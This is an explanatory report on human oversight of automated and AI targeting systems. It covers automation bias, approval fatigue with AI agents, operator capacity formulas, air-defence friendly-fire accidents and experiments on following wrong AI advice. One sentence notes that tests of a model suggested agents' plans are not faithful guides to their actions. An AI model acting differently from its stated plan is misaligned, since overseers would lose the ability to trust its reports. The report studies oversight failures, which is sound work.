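Recent research on AI agents has found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or contained a defect that the checks missed.

Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail. They often missed the silent ones, despite working and checking throughout, and still felt highly confident. Some ran general tests that couldn't reveal the defect, and some found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A supervisor's activity and confidence would therefore be poor indicators of whether the supervision works. Targeting software that labels a bus as a military truck also gives no error message, so its mistakes are more like the silent defects.

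Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the AI's work at first, then stopped after seeing that it did a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Many agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also cites experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The British tests of Mythos 5 suggest that this is unwise. The paper's argument is based on other people's studies, and the evidence that AI agents erode their supervisors' skills is still early.

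Newer AI is also a concern because it automates more of the reasoning. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that people can supervise a narrow program because they can compare the score it produces with what they know about the wider context. But a general-purpose model automates the analysis that people would use to make this comparison. Checking it thoroughly means redoing much of the work, so an organisation saves time largely by checking less.

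Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A military that compared systems only on accuracy could badly underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

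### One operator, many machines

Militaries would like one person to supervise several drones or robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple formula for the largest number a person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. If neglect time is 50 seconds and interaction time is 10 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of machines one operator can handle, is 50/10 + 1 = 6. The operator spends 10 seconds on the first machine and then has 50 seconds to help five others before the first needs attention again.

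But interaction time tends to rise as machines are added. The operator has to decide which machine to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and give the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich expect the first two steps to take longer with more machines. If the average interaction lasts 15 seconds instead of 10, the fan-out drops to 4.3.

An operator with six machines also has no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance worsened significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could supervise only four machines, even if each interaction still took 10 seconds.

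Emergencies further reduce the number of machines one operator can handle, because the basic formula ignores the time machines spend waiting for help. If all six machines need help at once, the operator finishes with the last one after a minute. If each will crash or attack the wrong object unless it gets help within 20 seconds, the operator can save only two.

Requests that arrive at random also overlap. If each of the six machines independently needs attention one-sixth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. In war, problems are unlikely to be independent, since an enemy who jams one drone will probably jam those near it.

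Cummings and Mitchell add average waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of 15 seconds, the example gives 50/25 + 1 = 3 machines. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of them were serving officers or in military training. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest listed times and targets in a table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

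Lack of awareness caused most of the delay, accounting for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Waits due to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

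More computer advice didn't always help. One version warned of upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version. They also present their formula as an upper limit, so a safe number of drones could be lower still.

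### How well does the evidence apply to weapons?

Most of this evidence comes from factories, cockpits and laboratories. A soldier who could die if a missile gets through has a stronger reason to stay alert than a student in an experiment, but the wartime radar operators also had a strong reason and still missed submarines. The evidence on how people lose skill over a career comes mainly from workplaces; short experiments are a poor way to study it.

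Researchers who study real control rooms have doubts about laboratory findings. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that existing models of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They call for more research on the problems that designers of real workplaces face and less in constrained, artificial situations.

Accident reports cover real operations but mainly show failures. A wrongful shootdown leads to an inquiry, while a sailor who cancels a mistaken engagement in time may leave little or no record. If investigators know of ten mistakes that supervisors missed, the supervisors' success rate could be 50 per cent (if they caught ten others) or 99.9 per cent (if they caught 10,000).

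Experiments avoid this problem because researchers count the faults people catch as well as the ones they miss. But to get enough data in a few hours, researchers usually have to include many more faults than a good system would produce. Participants who have just seen several faults are probably more watchful than a crew that hasn't seen one for months.

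## What went wrong in air-defence accidents?

Air-defence crews working with automated systems have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft, and official inquiries have reconstructed several of these accidents. Two of the best documented, which killed three airmen in total, involved US Army Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait, near a Patriot battery that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both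 men on board the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

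The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of friendly flights. The board uses "autonomous" to describe the battery's isolation from headquarters, not a machine acting alone.

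The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but taught them little about spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between classification and impact, so the crew may have had somewhat longer, depending on the missile's flight time.

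According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found that the missile crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

### The F-18

Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

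On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor switched to its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, and the seeker found a US Navy F-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

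Commanders had intended standby as a safeguard, but the computer would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The officer believed he could still decide whether to fire after the order to get ready. Requiring explicit consent for each shot would have prevented that order from triggering a launch. It might not have saved White, because the officer could still have believed the false track and approved the launch.

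Official accounts describe the launch differently. A news report in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of failures involving AI, quotes a Central Command summary in which operators were sure they had detected a real missile and the command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. In that account, somebody deliberately fired at a false target. The accounts may describe the same order, since bringing the launchers to ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but does not specify which.

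Hawley's account also changed. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that the Patriot had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 version, the track on the screen was false from the start, and the aircraft happened to be in the wrong place.

The accounts also conflict over blame. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command had decided no disciplinary action was warranted. But Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. Hawley considers the proposed reprimand an obvious case of hindsight bias, and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F-18.

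### A warning from 1992

The accidents did not surprise Hawley. In 1992, after the Army had begun to rely on automatic mode, he wrote a paper on what research about automation implied for air defence. He urged the people developing the Patriot and its training to be cautious, but without success. Twelve years later, one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

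This is Hawley's account of his own foresight, but other evidence supports it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from the year of the accidents. In the briefing, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated.

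The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,600 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones.

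The board also blamed equipment problems that no Patriot crew could have fixed. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the links between Patriot units, radar aircraft and warships were too weak to give them all the same picture. Even a better-trained crew, with more reason to doubt the screen, would have had little more information to check it against.

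Hawley and his colleagues investigated the accidents for the Army in 2004. They blamed designers and commanders more than crews, who had done what the Army taught them. Developers had automated every function they could. In *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley calls this underlying problem "undisciplined automation". Parasuraman and Riley call much the same thing "abuse".

His conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated fits the Tornado case quite well. The crew had a minute in which they could have held their fire, but they were not in the habit of questioning the computer. Yet the British board called them "fully trained", so more training of the same kind might only have made them faster. The conclusion fits the F-18 case less well, because the commanders were already trying to restrain the computer. They needed to understand more clearly what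 each setting did.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. A new setting, Weapon Safe, requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and replaces the improvised use of standby.

Training changed less. Armed Forces Journal reports that Hawley's team demonstrated a course that developed judgement through deliberate practice. The Army made more training equipment available but did little to change the teaching. A Pentagon testing chief then reported that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

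### When the crew has better data than it uses

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. This accident suggests that crews should rely more on their computers, whereas the later Patriot accidents could suggest that they should rely on them less.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them. He fired about seven minutes after takeoff. US Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later found that the data Aegis had recorded showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

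The common claim that the crew disregarded correct data is only partly true. The right altitude was available on board, but the large screens did not show it. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, sailors had to read its altitude on a smaller display and compare successive numbers. The military code that one of them reported probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

Another possible cause is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for that other aircraft. Fogarty's team put more weight on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack, and judged that Aegis had worked as designed. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, concluded from his own ship's data that the airliner was no threat.

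In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) argues that US policy overrates human judgement compared with machine performance and relies on outdated assumptions about the time available. Montgomery, a US Navy officer, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm and destroy the ship before anyone can respond.

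The Vincennes case supports the doubts about human judgement, though her captain had minutes to decide rather than the imaginary crew's seconds. Full automation might not have saved the airliner either, because Aegis would have fired at the same aircraft if it had acted on the crew's label of "hostile".

Automation seems to have played a smaller part in the loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot the airliner down near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had kept its airspace open to civilian flights. Its investigators reported that the unit had moved its Tor-M1 missile system and failed to realign it, so the radar showed the airliner more than 100 degrees from its true direction. The operator tried to report the target, received no answer and fired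 without the permission he needed.

A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it considered Iran's explanation incomplete and blamed the Iranian authorities' recklessness and incompetence. If the Iranian account is right, the operator had too much control over the launch. A technical lock that only headquarters could release might have protected the airliner, but it would also have disarmed the unit if communications failed during a real attack.

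### Friendly fire since 2024

The US Navy had a similar accident in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at two American F-18s as they returned to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship missile like those Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at the carrier group. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

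The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, as had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. According to Air Force Times (2025), they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. After the first launch, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

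The published findings describe a human decision to fire and do not suggest an unintended automatic launch. Investigators concluded that the ship's commanding officer had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Faulty automated identification contributed. Navy officials told reporters that software problems affected IFF across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

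The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names only a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion as contributing factors. Training was a real problem, since the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. But sailors can hardly compensate for a fault in an identification system if they haven't been told about it.

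Investigators have established even less about automation in the friendly-fire losses of the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might mean ground-based missile batteries. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. Air Data News noted that neither government had publicly confirmed which weapon was responsible.

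*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported that Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their own raid had caused the confusion. By September the Congressional Research Service, which supplies analysis to US lawmakers, was listing the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The listing establishes which side fired but does not explain how the mistake happened.

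On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026) reported two days later, in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, that Central Command had blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in its preliminary assessment. The full investigation is still open.

### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts see accidents like those of 1988, 2003 and 2020 as signs of a wider decline. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue covers 11 short-range systems such as the Phalanx, 11 that defend a larger area, and six that mainly intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts described each system's automated functions and major upgrades and, where they could find the figures, how fast it reacts and how many targets it can track or engage at once.

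They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some decisions to attack, because the systems are too fast, their tasks too complex and the demands on operators too great for them to deliberate. They also use the word to describe the gradual shrinking of the human role.

The catalogue is useful evidence of what the machines can do, but it contains little about how crews use them. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing and defence ministries' press releases. They acknowledge that they could not observe the systems in operation and often do not know the rules of engagement. Crews may keep a system in manual mode for most of its service even if it has an automatic mode. A short reaction time means that the machine can fire quickly, which does not necessarily mean that the crew has little time to think.

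Bode and Watts examined the Patriot accidents and the loss of three airliners, including Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. These case studies provide more information about crews, but they cover only failures.

One clear case is enough to show that human control is sometimes meaningless, and Hawley's account of the F-18 provides one. An officer with full authority gave an order that caused a launch he did not intend. A handful of accidents cannot show that control has declined in general, which would require evidence that such failures have become more common as automation has increased. The Vincennes and flight 752 shootdowns are weak examples of a decline because in both cases people chose to fire and could have chosen otherwise.

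### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Hawley's count of two friendly aircraft in 11 Patriot engagements looks like a failure rate. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory, where he worked, called the resulting 18 per cent unacceptable. But the percentage depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts in the 2003 war | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 2, or 18% |
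| Coalition aircraft sorties | About 41,000 | 2, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Occasions when a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | 2, or roughly 1 in a million or fewer |
| Wrong engagements that a crew had a chance to prevent | Unknown | At least 2 |

The 18 per cent figure depends partly on how many missiles Iraq fired. If the Patriots had engaged 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 per cent, even though the crews would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. The sample is also very small. Even if the 11 engagements were independent trials under constant conditions, they would be compatible with a long-run share of about 2 to 52 per cent.

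Counting only wrongful shootdowns also leaves out what the system prevented. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. When a Patriot in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud in 1991, the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a government report quoted in another AI Incident Database entry. Orders to hold fire more often might have saved the Tornado and the F-18, but at some risk to the people the Patriots were protecting.

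The number missing from the table's last row matters most for judging human control, but mistakes that crews stop in time may leave no record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with the Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but doesn't say how many there were.

Some near misses become public. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Patriot targeted a third coalition aircraft in 2003 without shooting it down. The Defense Science Board describes what may be the same encounter, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The investigation of the Gettysburg found that the ship had targeted a third F-18 but not fired at it. Investigators were examining that night's events only because the ship had already fired at two others.

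## How often do people follow wrong AI advice about targets?

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show what share of wrong advice people follow. Published rates range from about 4 to 65 per cent, both because people behaved differently in different tasks and because researchers calculated the rates in different ways.

### An aid that was usually right

Researchers on automation bias still cite an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched several gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could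 be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. They also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that 39 of the 40 people with the aid followed wrong instructions at least once. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right when 94 per cent were.

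Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. These averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events.

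Cummings had earlier also found the potential for automation bias in a test of software for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance.

### Random advice from a robot

The students in the flight simulator could have spotted every wrong instruction by looking at another part of the screen. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they cannot check the AI's advice.

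In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates played the operator of an armed drone in 12 trials. Each trial began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

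The researchers showed the students images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told the students that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot described itself as fallible and left the decision to the student. It could not analyse images, and it disagreed with the student's first answer in half of the trials, whether that answer was right or wrong. Nobody told the students how well they were doing.

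Students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and kept it 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. In 61.9 per cent of disagreements, their decision on whether to fire also went against their first identification.

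The 58.3 per cent is not quite the rate at which students followed wrong advice, because the robot was sometimes right by chance. The published averages allow an estimate. Suppose there were 1,000 disagreements and the first answer was right in 721 of them, the same proportion as in the whole experiment. Students reversed 583 answers and ended up with 538 right ones. If *x* is the number of right answers they gave up, then they corrected 583 − *x* wrong ones, so:

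721 − *x* + (583 − *x*) = 538, which gives *x* = 383

They therefore abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers (383 out of 721) and corrected about 72 per cent of their wrong ones (200 out of 279). This fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that students who were right at first were less likely to give in.

A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced even more reversals. Participants changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

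Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time, but that would have been difficult in 12 trials. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time and a good adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time will disagree in 37 per cent of trials if their errors are independent. That is between four and five times in 12 trials on average, and the robot disagreed six times. When they disagree, the good adviser is right 61 per cent of the time, so someone who believed the robot was that good would have been sensible to switch every time.

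The students wrongly assumed that the robot was competent. They had almost no evidence for this beyond a practice trial, in which it was programmed to agree with them. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. An officer who receives new targeting software with no record of its errors could easily make the same assumption.

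### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to air defence and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with some features hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

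After each first answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Overall, participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The rate in the robot experiments was far higher, but the 23 per cent figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and gave no reason to switch. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it should have matched about half the time. The switching rate after a disagreement could therefore have been up to twice as high.

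A well-trained human analyst swayed participants most. When the adviser was still in training, participants changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. But the average participant got only 2.65 rounds right, when guessing would produce 2.5. Many people could barely do the task, and giving up a guess when an adviser disagrees does not clearly show too much trust in the adviser.

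Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that the chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which they measured through questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for people in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. On this view, complete beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts use it about the right amount.

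The curve counts all switches, whether or not they were mistakes, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experts ignored more bad advice, more good advice or both. The far end of the curve also describes very few people, since the average score for AI background was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86. A separate comparison among people who had done poorly in practice provides better evidence. Among their switches that followed AI advice, the share that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

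### West Point cadets

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

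Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

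Even these figures seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI repeated the mistake, so the participant could not switch to the wrong answer. Participants who had first judged the target correctly were therefore more likely to switch to the wrong answer than these figures show.

The study's measure of algorithm aversion has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues count a participant as averse in any round where they received correct advice and did not switch to it. They report this in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. But the measure also appears to count a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept her answer when the AI agreed. Since only about half of the advice was correct, the measure could hardly exceed 50 per cent, and a participant who identified every aircraft correctly from the start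 would score close to that maximum.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that exactly half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public). Of the cadets' 516 rounds, 258 would then have had wrong advice, which would have contradicted a right first answer in about 199. Cadets followed the wrong advice in 20 of those 199, or 10 per cent. In the other 258 rounds, correct advice would have contradicted a wrong first answer in about 59. Cadets switched in 29 of those and kept their wrong answer in the other 30, or 51 per cent.

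| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI disagreed (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Reported "aversion", share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI disagreed (estimate) | 51% | 80% |

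These estimates depend on how accurate the first answers were under time pressure, which may have differed from the practice scores. If both groups were right 65 per cent of the time, cadets would have given up 12 per cent of their right answers and the public 28 per cent, so the difference in automation bias would remain. Cadets would have kept 68 per cent of their wrong answers and the public 72 per cent, so the difference in aversion would almost disappear. The data are therefore good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but poor evidence on whether the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

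### Can bias and aversion vary separately?

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the similar aversion rates that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Their measure does little to support this, but the general point is right. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each approves ten of the wrong ones. The first rejects 50 of the 950 correct recommendations and the second rejects 500. They have the same automation bias, but the second officer is far more averse to the software's advice.

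Someone who becomes more reluctant to change their mind will follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. Someone who gets better at telling which advice is correct will make fewer errors of both kinds. A military that measured only automation bias could not tell these two people apart, and might conclude that training had improved its officers' judgment when it had only made them more reluctant to change their minds.

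The cadets seem to have paid attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group switched almost equally often in both cases. Cadets were also more cautious in their opinions, with slightly more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreement.

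### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. All cadets also have basic military training and expect to use such technology in combat.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent. A person who can recognise the aircraft has a good reason to ignore an adviser who cannot, whatever they have learned about AI. Practice scores did not predict automation bias in the statistical model, but this does not rule out skill as an explanation, because skill has two opposing effects on the outcome that the model used. More skilled people are harder to mislead, but they also start with more right answers that wrong advice could change. These effects could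 partly cancel out.

Another difficulty is that the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that the ability to recognise an aircraft does not change with time and that the average person still knows little about AI. They accept, however, that some of the cadets' greater AI background came from recent exposure. Because the two groups answered in different years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those three years, though surveying civilian students in 2025 would have helped.

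Other differences matter less but are also reasons for caution. Only 45 per cent of the cadets whom the course director contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. No participant was reviewing real targets as part of a job.

### Fifty wrong recommendations

To illustrate the effect of these rates, suppose a decision-support system wrongly recommends 50 civilian vehicles as targets. A reviewer correctly judges each one to be civilian before seeing the software's label, then may change the answer. If the reviewer changes it, the wrong recommendation passes.

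| People whose rate the reviewer matches | Published rate | Wrong targets passed | Estimated rate when the first answer was right | Wrong targets passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4 | 10% | 5 |
| Comparison group from the public | 18.2% | 9 | 35% | 17 |
| Students advised by the robot | 58.3% | 29 | 53% | 27 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from which rounds the researchers counted. By the published rates, the students with the robot were misled three times as often as members of the public were in the aircraft task. Among people who were right at first, the estimated ratio is only about one and a half.

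Even the best result leaves a problem, because the cadets had been right about all 50 vehicles in this example and would have passed none of them without the software. The software might still be worth having if it caught enough of the cadets' own errors, as the aid in the flight simulator did for the students.

### Why do the rates differ?

People can resist bad advice more easily when they can check it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide. In the robot experiments, they had only a brief memory of a symbol that had vanished. But the chance to check is not enough. The students in the flight simulator had accurate gauges and still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. They were also busy with the joystick, and checking the gauges took attention away from it.

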